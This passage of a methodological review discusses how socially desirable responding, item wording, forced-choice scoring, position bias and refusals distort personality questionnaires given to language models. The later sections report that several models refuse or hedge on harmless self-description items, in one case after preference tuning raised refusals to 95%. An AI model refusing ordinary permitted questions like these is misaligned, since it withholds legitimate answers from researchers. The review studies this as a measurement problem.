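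The contrast between tasks is convincing, but the evidence for the role of post-training is mixed. Llama 3.1 70B supports such a role, since its base version rated trans women 0.18 points lower, much as people did. Mistral 7B does not, since it rated them 0.17 points higher before instruction tuning and 0.15 points higher after. Many base models also gave unusable answers. The study does establish that a method that reduces socially desirable responding in people needs a separate test on models.

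### Making the items neutral

Another approach is to change the items so that neither agreeing nor disagreeing looks better. Martin Bäckström, Fredrik Björklund and their colleagues at Lund University have tested this in people for nearly two decades, and their results are the best experimental evidence on what produces the general factor of personality.

*Higher-order factors in a five-factor personality inventory* (2007) describes 2,019 people who answered a 100-item Big Five questionnaire online. A model with one general factor above the five traits fit the data well, and in a subsample of 196 people that factor correlated with social desirability. In *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2009) then found that one such factor accounted for almost all the variance the five traits shared in three questionnaires.

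The 2009 study also reworded the items of one questionnaire to make them less desirable. People who scored low on desirable responding answered the original and neutral versions in much the same way, while high scorers answered them quite differently. The product $d_j s_i$ in the response equation predicts this, because changing an item's desirability weight $d_j$ should hardly affect the answers of someone whose $s_i$ is near zero.

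Bäckström and Björklund (2013) looked at the loadings of single items. They reverse-scored the items first, so a high average rating meant that people generally claimed the trait. Items with higher average ratings tended to load more strongly on the first component, with correlations of .50 in a sample of 1,698 people, .42 in one of 1,388 and .62 in one of 878. Each sample answered a different questionnaire. A real disposition to be decent could also produce this pattern, so they then ran an experiment.

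They asked psychology students with no training in test construction to reword ten items each in 15 minutes. The instructions gave the example of changing "Love to help others" to "Have a need to help others". Seventy students produced 700 new items, of which 607 were usable. Another 72 students rated how desirable these and the originals were. They built a new questionnaire from the items that had become significantly less desirable, and 127 people rated themselves on both the original and the new items.

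| | Original items | Neutral items |
|---|---|---|
| First component, items grouped in pairs | 27.8% | 19.8% |
| Average correlation between the five scales | .27 | .09 |
| First component, five scale scores | 43% | 30% |
| Range of Cronbach's alpha | 0.70 to 0.88 | 0.52 to 0.85 |

The third row is calculated from the published correlations between scales. Five unrelated scales would give 20%, or somewhat more in a sample of 127, so the neutral questionnaire had little general factor left.

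Lower reliability explains only a small part of this drop. The average alpha fell from 0.83 to 0.72, which on its own would have reduced the average correlation from .27 to about .23. The negative correlations between some of the neutral scales, such as openness and conscientiousness (−.27), are a more serious caveat because they pull the average down. The average absolute correlation is .18. Rewording therefore removed most of what all five scales had in common, but it didn't make them independent.

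In *Is the general factor of personality based on evaluative responding?*, Bäckström and Björklund (2016) found a robust general factor with standard items and an unreliable one with neutral items. When they made the neutral items evaluative again, the general factor returned, which makes it less likely that neutral wording had shrunk the factor simply by making items vague. Bäckström's project report, *Value Neutral Items Increase the Theoretical Relevance and Practical Usefulness*, adds that the factor grows when items become more evaluative. If a broad disposition produced the five traits, any questionnaire that measured those traits well should also have shown the general factor, whatever the tone of its items.

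Pettersson, Turkheimer and colleagues (2012) reached a similar conclusion without rewording anything. In *The General Factor of Personality and Evaluation*, they used the sets of flattering and unflattering words described earlier. Among their 619 participants, "unambitious" and "workaholic" fell at the same end of the general factor, despite their opposite meanings.

Neutral items still seem to measure personality. In the 2013 experiment, scores on the neutral and original versions of each scale correlated between .60 and .84. In *Criterion validity is maintained when items are evaluatively neutralized*, Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2014) found that neutral and original versions predicted three sets of behaviours about equally well. The participants rated those behaviours themselves, though, so the study didn't test either version against observed behaviour.

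Neutral wording is harder to achieve for values than for personality. Describing a tidy person without praise is easy, but asking neutrally whether someone tells the truth is much harder. An item about honesty that is reworded until it no longer sounds good may no longer be about honesty. Neutral also has to mean neither approved nor disapproved, rather than neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Loneliness, for example, is unpleasant but hardly shameful, so Plisiecki and colleagues used separate ratings for approval and pleasantness.

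### Partialling out a desirability scale

A cheaper correction leaves the questionnaire alone and adds a second one that measures desirable responding. The analyst then removes whatever the trait scales share with it, which is called partialling out. For scales $x$ and $y$ and a desirability scale $d$, the correlation that remains is

$$r_{xy\cdot d} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xd}\,r_{yd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xd}^2)(1-r_{yd}^2)}}$$

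The partial correlation between $x$ and $y$, controlling for the desirability score $d$, is roughly their correlation among respondents with the same $d$. If the two scales correlate only because both reflect desirable responding, and $d$ measures it perfectly, the partial correlation is zero.

The 127 people in the rewording experiment also completed two desirability scales, so the two corrections can be compared using their results. One scale measured impression management (presenting oneself well to others) and the other self-deception (sincerely seeing oneself too favourably). Applying the formula to the published correlations gives these averages.

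| Correction | Average correlation between the five scales |
|---|---|
| None | .27 |
| Impression management partialled out | .21 |
| Self-deception partialled out | .12 |
| Neutral items | .09 |

Partialling out self-deception appears to work almost as well as rewording, but the self-deception scale seems to measure both emotional stability and bias. It correlated at .58 with the original emotional stability scale and at .66 with the neutral one. If flattering wording caused the correlation, it should have been weaker with the neutral scale. Partialling out self-deception removes about a third of the variance in the original emotional stability scores (.58² = .34), some of which probably reflects real emotional stability.

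McCrae and Costa made this objection in their 1983 paper "Social desirability scales: More substance than style". It applies most strongly when the socially approved answer describes good conduct, because someone who behaves well can score high on a desirability scale by answering truthfully.

In the fifty-item example, partialling out a perfect measure of desirable responding would correctly reduce the correlation between the balanced scales from .73 to 0 and the first component's share of the variance from 78% to 20%. But a real disposition to be organised, calm and kind could have produced the same data. If the desirability scale measures that disposition, because respondents who have it can honestly claim good conduct, partialling would also reduce the correlation to 0, and the analyst would wrongly report that the general factor was an artifact.

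Partialling can also remove too little if the desirability scale is noisy. If the scale's reliability is 0.8, partialling leaves a correlation of .35 between the trait scales, and the first component still explains 48% of their variance. An analyst could mistake this remainder for a real disposition even if desirable responding had produced all of it. The size of a factor after partialling is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst knows how reliable the desirability scale is and how much real conduct it measures.

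Some evidence suggests that the evaluative factor contains real content in people. In 2014, Bäckström and Björklund measured it as the difference between a person's scores on evaluative and neutral items. Bäckström reports that people who described themselves more positively received better job-performance ratings from their superiors, even after controlling for the Big Five. He also reports that the factor in self-ratings did not match the one in ratings by people who knew the participants. The superiors may have been rewarding confidence, but the job-performance result is still a good reason not to treat everything evaluative as noise.

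Desirability scales are probably even less suitable for language models than for people, because a model may truthfully make claims that hardly any person could. A model that has been trained to report its mistakes, and reliably does, can accurately agree that it never covers them up. Another model might agree because it sounds good. Partialling out desirability scores would treat the two alike and could remove the difference in honesty that the researcher most wanted to measure.

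### Neutral wording for language models

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tried neutral wording on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini, using political survey questions on subjects such as refugees and health insurance. They had each model answer as 5,441 invented Americans with given ages, ethnicities and political views, then compared the results with the answers of the same number of real survey respondents.

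They measured how much further the invented population leaned towards the approved answer than the real one did, on a scale from −1 to +1. With the original wording, this gap averaged +0.22 for the smaller Llama model, +0.12 for the larger one and +0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. The reworded version put all ten questions in the third person ("How would this respondent assess...") and removed evaluative words such as "good" and "bad" from four of them.

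The average absolute gap fell from 0.31 to 0.25 for the smaller Llama model and from 0.20 to 0.15 for GPT-4.1-mini, but rose from 0.18 to 0.22 for the larger Llama model. Only the smaller Llama model's change was statistically reliable across questions. Third-person wording alone reliably narrowed the gap for both the smaller Llama model and GPT-4.1-mini, so removing evaluative words may have contributed little. Promising that nobody would judge the answers, a remedy used with people, widened GPT-4.1-mini's gap by 0.07.

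These results are only indirect evidence about personality questionnaires. On every question with an approved answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one, so the gap may partly measure political leaning. The models were also imitating people, and three models are too few to show whether a factor between models shrinks.

A better test would give a large panel of models both a standard Big Five questionnaire and a neutral one, then compare the first components of the scale scores. *The NB5I* (Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues, 2023) provides a suitable neutral questionnaire of 120 items, developed for people. Researchers should present each version both one item at a time and all at once, because recognising the test could still change a model's answers. Even in people, it is unclear whether neutral items help when the situation encourages a good impression. Bäckström collected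 data on this and reports no clear results.

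## Forced-choice questionnaires

Rewording an item until it no longer sounds flattering is difficult, and for a trait like honesty it may be impossible. A forced-choice questionnaire keeps the flattering words but asks the respondent to pick the statement that fits best instead of rating each one. For example, the choice might be between "I finish what I start" and "I make friends easily". The respondent can't agree with both, and if both sound equally good, a preference for approved answers doesn't favour either.

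### What a comparison cancels

Suppose a model chooses whichever statement it would have rated higher. By the response equation, the difference between its ratings of statements $j$ and $l$ is

$$x_{ij} - x_{il} = k_j t_i - k_l t'_i + (d_j - d_l)\,s_i + (e_{ij} - e_{il})$$

where $t_i$ and $t'_i$ are the traits that the two statements measure. The midpoint and the directional bias $b_i$ are part of both ratings, so they cancel. This happens whatever the keying, so the questionnaire doesn't need reverse-keyed items to remove yes-saying. Desirable responding leaves the term $(d_j - d_l)\,s_i$, which disappears only if the two statements are equally approved.

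Suppose a model is mildly conscientious ($t = 0.5$), average in extraversion ($t' = 0$) and prone to both habits ($b = 0.6$ and $s = 0.6$). If both statements have a desirability weight of 1, the model would rate them 4.7 and 4.2, and the difference of 0.5 is exactly the difference between its two trait levels. If the statement about friends had a weight of only 0.5, the model would rate it 3.9. The difference would then be 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from desirable responding.

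Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, give a simpler reason why yes-saying disappears, which is that nobody can endorse every statement in a block. Forced choice cancels desirable responding less reliably because it relies on desirability ratings averaged over many judgments, and two statements that are equal on average may be unequal for a particular model.

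### Scores with a fixed total

Traditional scoring awards points for each choice. In an example from Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, a block contains four statements about relaxing easily, being careful over detail, enjoying work with others and setting high standards. The statement most like the respondent adds 2 points to its scale, the one least like the respondent adds 0, and the other two add 1 each. Every respondent therefore gets 4 points per block and the same total across all scales. Scores with a fixed total are called ipsative.

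An ipsative profile shows which of a model's traits are strong relative to its other traits, so it can't show that one model is higher than another on every trait. A model that is organised, calm, kind, sociable and curious to the same high degree gets the same five scores as a model that is equally low on all five.

The fixed total also determines the average correlation between scales. If $k$ scales each have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlate at $\bar r$ on average, the variance of their sum is $k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,\bar r\,\sigma^2$. Because the sum is the same for every model, this variance must be zero, which gives

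$$\bar r = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

With five scales, the average correlation is −.25 whatever the models are like. Centring forward-keyed scales has the same effect. The table below applies the result to the fifty-item example, assuming balanced keying for the ratings and equal correlations between all pairs of scales.

| What differs between models | Ratings: correlation between scales | Ratings: first component | Ipsative scores: correlation between scales | Ipsative scores: first component |
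|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated traits | 0 | 20% | −.25 | 25% |
| Five unrelated traits and desirable responding | .73 | 78% | −.25 | 25% |
| One broad disposition behind all five traits | .73 | 78% | −.25 | 25% |

Ipsative scoring would remove a general factor whether it came from desirable responding or from real differences between models in a broad disposition. Researchers who find the factor in ratings but not in ipsative scores therefore can't conclude from this alone that desirable responding caused it.

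Adding scales weakens the constraint on the correlations, which average only −.03 with 30 scales, but it doesn't bring back the general factor. Ipsative scoring holds the sum of all the scales constant, so the sum has zero variance however many scales there are. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares also warn that principal component analysis of ipsative scores produces artificial components that contrast traits with each other.

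Correlations with outside measures are constrained too, because the covariances of the scales with any other variable must add up to zero. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, checked whether this mattered in their data. They had GPT-5.4 play 50 fictional characters in 500 social situations and choose between faking an emotion, changing what the character felt and showing the character's feelings openly. They then repeated the test, this time having the model rate each option separately from 1 to 5.

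Every significant correlation with a personality trait had the same direction in the rating and choice formats, so the choice format had not created those results. None of the correlations with agreeableness was significant. More agreeable characters rated all three options slightly higher, but two of the three correlations were negative in the choice format, where the options share a fixed total and can hardly all rise together.

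### Recovering levels from choices

In *Item response modeling of forced-choice questionnaires*, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares replaced point scoring with a statistical model of how respondents choose between items. The model belongs to item response theory (IRT), a family of models that predict each answer from the respondent's traits and the properties of the item. It builds on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's proposal in the 1920s that people compare two things by how strongly each appeals to them at that moment.

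In the notation of this topic, the version that Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, describe gives each statement a utility for each respondent:

$$u_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_j\,\eta_{ia} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the statement's average appeal, $\eta_{ia}$ is respondent $i$'s level on trait $a$, $\lambda_j$ is the loading, and the noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$ has variance $\psi_j^2$. The respondent chooses the statement with the higher utility. If statement $l$ measures trait $b$, the probability of choosing $j$ over $l$ is

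$$P(j \text{ over } l) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j - \mu_l + \lambda_j\,\eta_{ia} - \lambda_l\,\eta_{ib}}{\sqrt{\psi_j^2 + \psi_l^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a standard normal score into a probability. The analyst estimates the trait levels that make the observed choices most plausible. Nothing in the formula requires them to add up to a fixed total.

The loadings determine whether the choices contain enough information to estimate those levels. The next table gives the probability of picking the first statement for a respondent one standard deviation above average on both traits and for one who is equally far below. In this example, both statements have the same average appeal and each utility has a total variance of 1.

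| Loadings of the two statements | Both traits high | Both traits low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.8 and −0.8 | 97% | 3% |

When both statements are keyed the same way and load equally, the choice depends only on the difference between the traits, so the two respondents are indistinguishable. Unequal loadings separate them slightly. In a mixed pair, with one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed statement, the choice depends on the sum of the traits, which separates the respondents almost perfectly.

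Schulte and colleagues simulated questionnaires with 5 to 30 traits and 100 to 1,000 respondents to see how much this matters. Their most relevant measure is the correlation between respondents' true and estimated averages across all traits, because that average is close to what a general factor measures. The correlation was high with mixed keying but low with same-keyed blocks and unrelated traits, where adding traits didn't raise it.

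Realistic correlations between the traits improved the same-keyed results, but the correlation never exceeded .85, even with 30 traits and unusually strong loadings, so the scores were still partly ipsative despite the better model. The problem was worst with 100 respondents, about twice as many as most studies of language models use.

### Mixed pairs bring desirability back

A mixed pair might set "I finish what I start" against "I keep others at a distance". For two approved traits, the forward-keyed statement has a desirability weight of about +1 and the reverse-keyed one about −1, so without noise the difference between the ratings becomes

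$$x_{ij} - x_{il} = t_i + t'_i + 2s_i$$

The pair measures the level of the two traits, but desirable responding now raises both scores, so a model that always picks the flattering statement will look both conscientious and sociable. Schulte and colleagues note that reversing a trait, by measuring neuroticism instead of emotional stability, only moves the problem elsewhere. This changes the signs of the loadings but leaves the statements as flattering or unflattering as before.

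In *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the trade-off between mixed keying and desirability matching in people. They built four questionnaires from one pool of statements, varying how much they used each method. Stricter matching made the questionnaires harder to fake, while more mixed blocks brought the scores closer to those from ratings. They consider a compromise feasible, partly because an earlier simulation produced reliable scores with only 20% mixed blocks.

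That compromise seems sensible for comparing job applicants on a single trait. It is less useful for studying a general factor, because most of the information about a respondent's overall level comes from the mixed blocks, which desirable responding distorts. Even if the other 80% of blocks were perfectly matched, they could do little to correct the error.

Pairing flattering words from opposite ends of the same trait, such as "assertive" and "modest" from the word sets that Pettersson and colleagues used, would avoid the conflict. "Assertive" would get $t_i + s_i$ and "modest" $-t_i + s_i$, so the difference would be $2t_i$, which contains neither habit. Researchers could measure several traits this way and factor-analyse the scores as usual. The main obstacle is finding a flattering opposite for every trait. "Easy-going" might work as the opposite of "thorough", but honesty has no obvious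 flattering opposite.

### Thirty matched pairs and nine models

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji tested matched pairs of statements on language models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They began with 100 Big Five statements, dropped two about voting, and used an optimisation program to select 30 pairs from the other 98. The two statements in each pair measure different traits. Every trait appears 12 times, and every combination of two traits appears three times.

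The program first made the largest desirability gap within any pair as small as possible, then minimised the overall mismatch. On the 9-point desirability scale, the largest gap was 0.18 and the average was 0.03. One pair contains "Am the life of the party" and "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy", and another contains "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself". To check the desirability ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers had both models rate 100 adjectives that already had human ratings. Each model's ratings correlated with the human averages at .95.

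The nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, played 50 personas with known Big Five scores. Each persona rated the 60 statements one at a time on a 7-point scale. It also compared the statements in their 30 pairs, on a 7-point scale from "left is much more accurate" to "right is much more accurate". Each persona did both tasks under instructions to be honest and again under instructions to make a good impression. Okada and colleagues scored the pairs with a graded version of the Thurstonian model.

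Matched pairs cut the number of significant shifts towards approved answers from all 45 to 4, but the other 41 weren't necessarily zero. With 50 personas and a strict correction for multiple tests, a shift had to be about half the standard deviation of the changes across personas to be significant. Still, the reduction was large for most models.

However, matched pairs measured the personas less accurately than ratings did. Okada and colleagues correlated the scores under honest instructions with the personas' known Big Five scores. The correlations were often higher for ratings, though most of those for matched pairs were still at least .50. The comparison somewhat favors ratings, since the models gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

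The keying of the pairs probably explains some of the loss as well. The inventory has 12 mixed pairs, which should help recover absolute levels, but all 12 involve neuroticism. If neuroticism is scored as emotional stability, the two items in each of the 30 pairs are keyed in the same direction. The comparisons therefore provide a lot of information about which traits are strongest within a persona, but very little about whether the persona is high or low on all five. The scoring model also assumes that the traits are independent, so it has no other source of information about a shared level.

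The personas' traits correlated as they do in people, at .31 on average in the approved direction. The personas therefore had a general factor, with a single component accounting for about 45% of the variance in their intended scores. By a rough calculation, if the pairs perfectly captured the differences between a persona's traits but nothing about its overall level, the scores would correlate with the true ones at about .74. The scores can therefore look quite good in a trait-by-trait check even if they miss the general factor.

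The same design affects how to interpret the drop from 45 shifts to 4. An instruction to make a good impression pushes all five traits in the approved direction. Pairs of same-keyed statements would hardly register an equal push on every trait, whether it came from flattery or from a real change in how the persona behaves. The matched pairs usefully prevent the models from flattering the persona on all five traits at once, but they would also largely hide a model that really was better on all five.

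Telling personas to fake their answers doesn't show whether a general factor exists across models in their default state, and nine models would be too few to tell. Researchers could give these 30 pairs to a large panel of models without personas, but for the reasons above, finding no general factor in the scores would be weak evidence that none exists.

### Ratings and rankings from six models

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, questioned six models without personas, asking how well each of 120 Big Five statements fitted the model's nature as an AI. In the rating test, each model rated one statement at a time on a 7-point scale, ten times over. In the forced-choice test, it ranked statements within blocks of three, each measuring a different trait. The researchers built five versions of this test to compare each statement with different alternatives,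 and showed each block in all six possible orders.

Their main evidence for forced choice is a consistency index with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Rankings | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

Rankings score higher than ratings for five of the six models, but the two columns measure different things. The index for ratings compares the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed halves of each scale, so directional bias lowers it. Llama's 0.33 corresponds to an average gap of 4.7 points between the halves, or a bias of about 2.3 points per answer. The index for rankings measures how often two statements keep their relative order when the block is rearranged. A model that ranked at random would score about 0.66, so 0.78 is only about 0.12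 above chance. The rankings were fairly stable, but the table doesn't show that they measured personality better than the ratings did.

Li, Shi and colleagues scored a forward-keyed statement +1 if the model ranked it first, 0 if second and −1 if third, and reversed the signs for reverse-keyed statements. In a block of statements keyed the same way, these points always add up to zero. Extraversion came out much lower in the rankings than in the ratings, and they suggest that the lower score is closer to what language models are really like, since models have no need for parties or friends. That may be so, but the models also ranked conscientious and agreeable statements highly, and because the total is fixed, some other trait had to score low.

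GPT-3.5 Turbo stood out from the other models in the ratings but not in the rankings. The rankings may have removed either a response style or a real difference in level. The matching on desirability was also much looser than in the study by Okada and colleagues. Statements in a block could differ by up to two points on a 10-point desirability scale, so a model could still pick the most flattering one.

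### The order of the statements

Comparing two statements removes the preference for agreeing but introduces a preference for the left or first statement. This preference adds $c_i$ to the difference between the statements when statement $j$ comes first and subtracts $c_i$ when $j$ comes second. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging cancels the effect. Without this, a scale whose statements come first in 8 of its 12 pairs is shifted by an average of $c_i/3$, so models that favour the first statement score too high on it.

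The order of the options can strongly affect which one a model chooses. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports 27 runs in which language models chose between two texts. They picked the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run, and in the median run the order decided 40% of the items. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position mattered most when the two options were almost equally attractive. Order may therefore especially affect pairs of statements matched for desirability, since matching makes them similarly attractive.

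According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, these position preferences vary from model to model, and telling a model that the options are in random order doesn't remove them. Changing the order is the only workable remedy when researchers can reach a model only through a company's interface. Okada and colleagues randomised which statement appeared on the left, which avoids systematically favouring any trait. But each persona compared each pair only once per instruction, so a position preference would still add noise to its scores. Li, Shi and colleagues showed every order, which is safer.

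Counterbalancing can also hide a model's bias toward an option's position. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 two-option dilemmas, each 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Because each option was B in half the trials, averaging over the two orders gave the same result as for a model with no preference.

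On 61% of the dilemmas, Opus mostly gave the same letter in both orders of the options when the researchers used a subscription client. The figure fell to 39% through the developer interface and 22% with reasoning switched on. An indifferent model would reach about 34% by chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 100% to 22% when the researchers enabled reasoning, so how they accessed a model could matter more than which model it was.

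In a forced-choice questionnaire, a model that always picks the same position gets a middling score on every scale, and one that does so half the time gets a profile about half as pronounced as it should be. Position bias could therefore create its own spurious component. Suppose all models had the same profile, with high conscientiousness and low extraversion, and differed only in how often position decided their choices. Their scores would then vary along a single dimension, from flat profiles to pronounced ones, even though their personalities were identical. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of items on which a model gives the same letter in both orders of the options, which would expose such a component.

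## Refusals, hedges and midpoint answers

Cautious answers can also give a model a flat profile. Many language models tend to avoid describing themselves, and the effect on the data depends on how they do it. The invented replies below are all to the item "I worry about things".

| Form of caution | Reply | What the data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't rate that." | nothing |
| Midpoint answer | "3" | 3 |
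| Disclaimer | "2, though as an AI I can only estimate." | 2 |
| Denial of inner states | "1. I don't have worries." | 1 |

A disclaimer doesn't affect the score as long as the parser, the program that extracts the answer, picks the right number. When text accompanied an answer, Plisiecki and colleagues took the leading digit. When a reply didn't follow the requested format, Contreras took the last valid number, because models sometimes repeat the scale before answering. The reply "2, on a scale of 1 to 5" would count as 2 under the first rule and 5 under the second. Contreras also had another model check every extracted answer, which should catch most such errors.

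Denials are harder to interpret. A model that denies having feelings may answer 1 to "I worry about things" and also 1 to "I keep my cool", because neither seems to apply to it. After reverse-scoring, these answers average 3, an ordinary level of neuroticism, but the estimated directional bias is −2, the most extreme no-saying possible. On a checklist of anxiety symptoms without reverse-keyed items, the same denials would look like a complete absence of anxiety. Such denials may also be part of the first component that Plisiecki and colleagues found.

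Some refusals imply an answer. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked to rate the statement that it can be mean to others. It replied that, as an AI without emotions or actions, it cannot be mean. Most readers would take that as strong disagreement, but it counted as a refusal because the model hadn't chosen an option. Another model refused to rate a statement in favour of deception, saying it would not promote dishonesty. Recording either reply as a 3 would make the model look meaner or more manipulative than its words suggest.

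### Refusals recorded as midpoint answers

Suppose a model usually answers 4.6 to "I finish what I start" and 1.4 to "I leave a mess", but refuses 60% of the time. If researchers record each refusal as a 3 and average over many runs, a usual answer $u$ with a refusal rate $r$ becomes

$$(1-r)\,u + 3r = u - r\,(u-3)$$

The shift is the refusal rate times the distance from the usual answer to the midpoint. Both answers are 1.6 points from the midpoint, so both move 0.96 points toward it, to 3.64 and 2.36. Reverse-scoring turns the 2.36 into 3.64, so the model's conscientiousness score falls from 4.6 to 3.64.

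A model that never refuses but has a weaker tendency toward desirable responding, with $s_i$ lower by 0.96, would give the same averages. Tests for yes-saying don't help, because the raw averages are still equally far from the midpoint on either side. The averages are also the same if the model actually answers 3 in 60% of runs, or if it moves every answer 60% of the way to the midpoint.

Hedging creates a general factor when models differ in how much they hedge. Let $h_i$ be the fraction of the distance to the midpoint by which model $i$ moves its answers. If all models would otherwise give the same usual answer $u_j$ to item $j$, the covariance between two items is

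$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_l) = (u_j - m)(u_l - m)\,\sigma_h^2$$

The term for hedging has the same form as the term for desirable responding, $d_j d_l\,\sigma_s^2$, with an item's distance from the midpoint in place of its desirability. Models mostly agree with desirable statements and reject undesirable ones, so the two patterns of loadings can be nearly identical. They differ on neutral items with an obvious answer, such as "I reply in writing", which hedging affects strongly and desirable responding hardly affects.

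Refusals recorded as 3s can create a large general factor. Suppose models taking the balanced fifty-item questionnaire with five unrelated traits have no response style, but refuse items at rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If they describe themselves favourably when they do answer, averaging 4.6 on every scale, the scales correlate at .68 and one component explains 74% of their variance. If their answers averaged 3, refusals would create no factor. Refusals are therefore a bigger concern for questionnaires on which models describe themselves favourably than for Meyer and colleagues' panel, whose models clustered near the midpoint.

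### What to do with missing answers

Dropping every model with a missing answer removes the refusal factor, but it often removes most of the panel too. If researchers asked each item in the example once, only about one model in 51 would answer all 50.

Plisiecki and colleagues used only complete sets of answers to estimate the item weights within each questionnaire. This left 31 of the 50 models for a 100-item personality inventory, but only 9 for the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory and 13 for a questionnaire about inner speech. The weights for some questionnaires about inner life therefore come from the minority of models that answered every item. Only two models were left for the COPE Inventory, which asks about ways of coping with stress. One component then explained 100% of the variance, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points.

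Dropping items keeps more models but changes what the questionnaire measures. In their analysis of single items, Plisiecki and colleagues included only those that at least 15 models had answered, which excluded all 60 COPE items.

If gaps are filled with the item's average across models instead of a 3, the scales in the example no longer correlate and the first component falls from 74% to 20%, because refusing moves a model towards the panel's average instead of towards an unusually unflattering answer. However, this method also shrinks real correlations between items, by a third in this example if each item is asked once. It also assumes that a refusing model would have answered like an average one, which the refusals about meanness and deception make doubtful.

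Plisiecki and colleagues filled gaps this way when calculating each model's questionnaire scores. Only 3.2% of the entries were missing at that stage, too few to have much effect on their dominant component. But 48 models had no COPE score, so the COPE column in the final analysis consisted of two real scores and 48 averages.

Another option is to force an answer, as Meyer and colleagues did by letting the open models give only valid answers. This leaves no gaps from refusals in those models' data, but a model that would otherwise have refused still had to give a number. If that number is a 3, forcing has the same effect as recording the refusal as a midpoint answer. If the number reflects a preference for a particular label, it adds to the directional bias. All ten prompting conditions forced the open models to answer, so the agreement between conditions doesn't show what would happen if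 these models could decline.

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, instead treated refusal as a variable of its own. They used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, each in its original form and in versions fine-tuned towards liberal or conservative American views. The six models responded freely to 105 political statements, 105 times each. Another model then sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". The first stage of their analysis estimates the probability that model $i$ declines to answer item $j$, which in standard form is

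$$P(\text{declines}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's general tendency to decline, $\beta_j$ is the level of that tendency at which the item has a 50% refusal rate, and $\alpha_j$ sets how sharply the item separates models that decline from those that don't. A second stage estimates how far left or right each model leans, using only the replies that express a position.

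The original GPT-3.5 declined to answer 92.55% of the time and the original Llama 55.02%, while the fine-tuned versions declined 0.42% to 12.56% of the time. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the original models are less ideologically biased than earlier studies suggested. That may be true of the text that users see, but a model can avoid most questions and still lean one way on the rest.

This approach is the most informative of these treatments because it keeps refusals without placing them on the agreement scale. In a larger panel, researchers could compute the first component from the answered items and check whether models' scores on it correlate with how often they decline to answer. Six models from two families are too few for that test, and the fine-tuning created most of the differences between them.

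### How often models refuse

Lee and colleagues gave standard personality tests to eight models, mostly open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. When the models answered freely, they refused 53.9% of the items on the Big Five Inventory, 49.5% on the IPIP-NEO and 45.7% on the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. A multiple-choice format reduced these rates to 30.8%, 28.1% and 27.7%.

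The prompt mattered as much as the format. The table shows refusal rates on the 44-item Big Five Inventory under three prompts that Lee and colleagues adapted from earlier studies.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 91% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 66% | 20% |
| OLMo 7B | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 100% | 55% | 11% |
| Tulu 2 7B after preference tuning | 100% | 98% | 95% |
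| Average of all eight models | 69% | 49% | 31% |

OLMo refused nearly everything or nothing, depending on the prompt. Training also affects refusals, as the two versions of Tulu show. Preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, raised Tulu's refusal rate from 11% to 95% under the third prompt.

Lee and colleagues also wrote their own test, TRAIT, which describes a situation and asks what the user should do. Models refused to answer only about 3% of these questions. Lee and colleagues suspect that the standard tests cause refusals because they ask models to introspect. This seems likely, although TRAIT also replaces the rating scale with four possible actions, which may be easier to choose between.

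Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, found fewer unusable answers in larger models. They gave six models 777 questions from 21 human questionnaires without an additional prompt. On average, 70.12% of the answers were valid, with a range from 49.94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87.26% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They describe two kinds of invalid answer: objections that an AI can't do what the item describes, and neutral replies that call both options equally good. The second kind is a hedge, so the roughly 30% of answers that were invalid were not all refusals.

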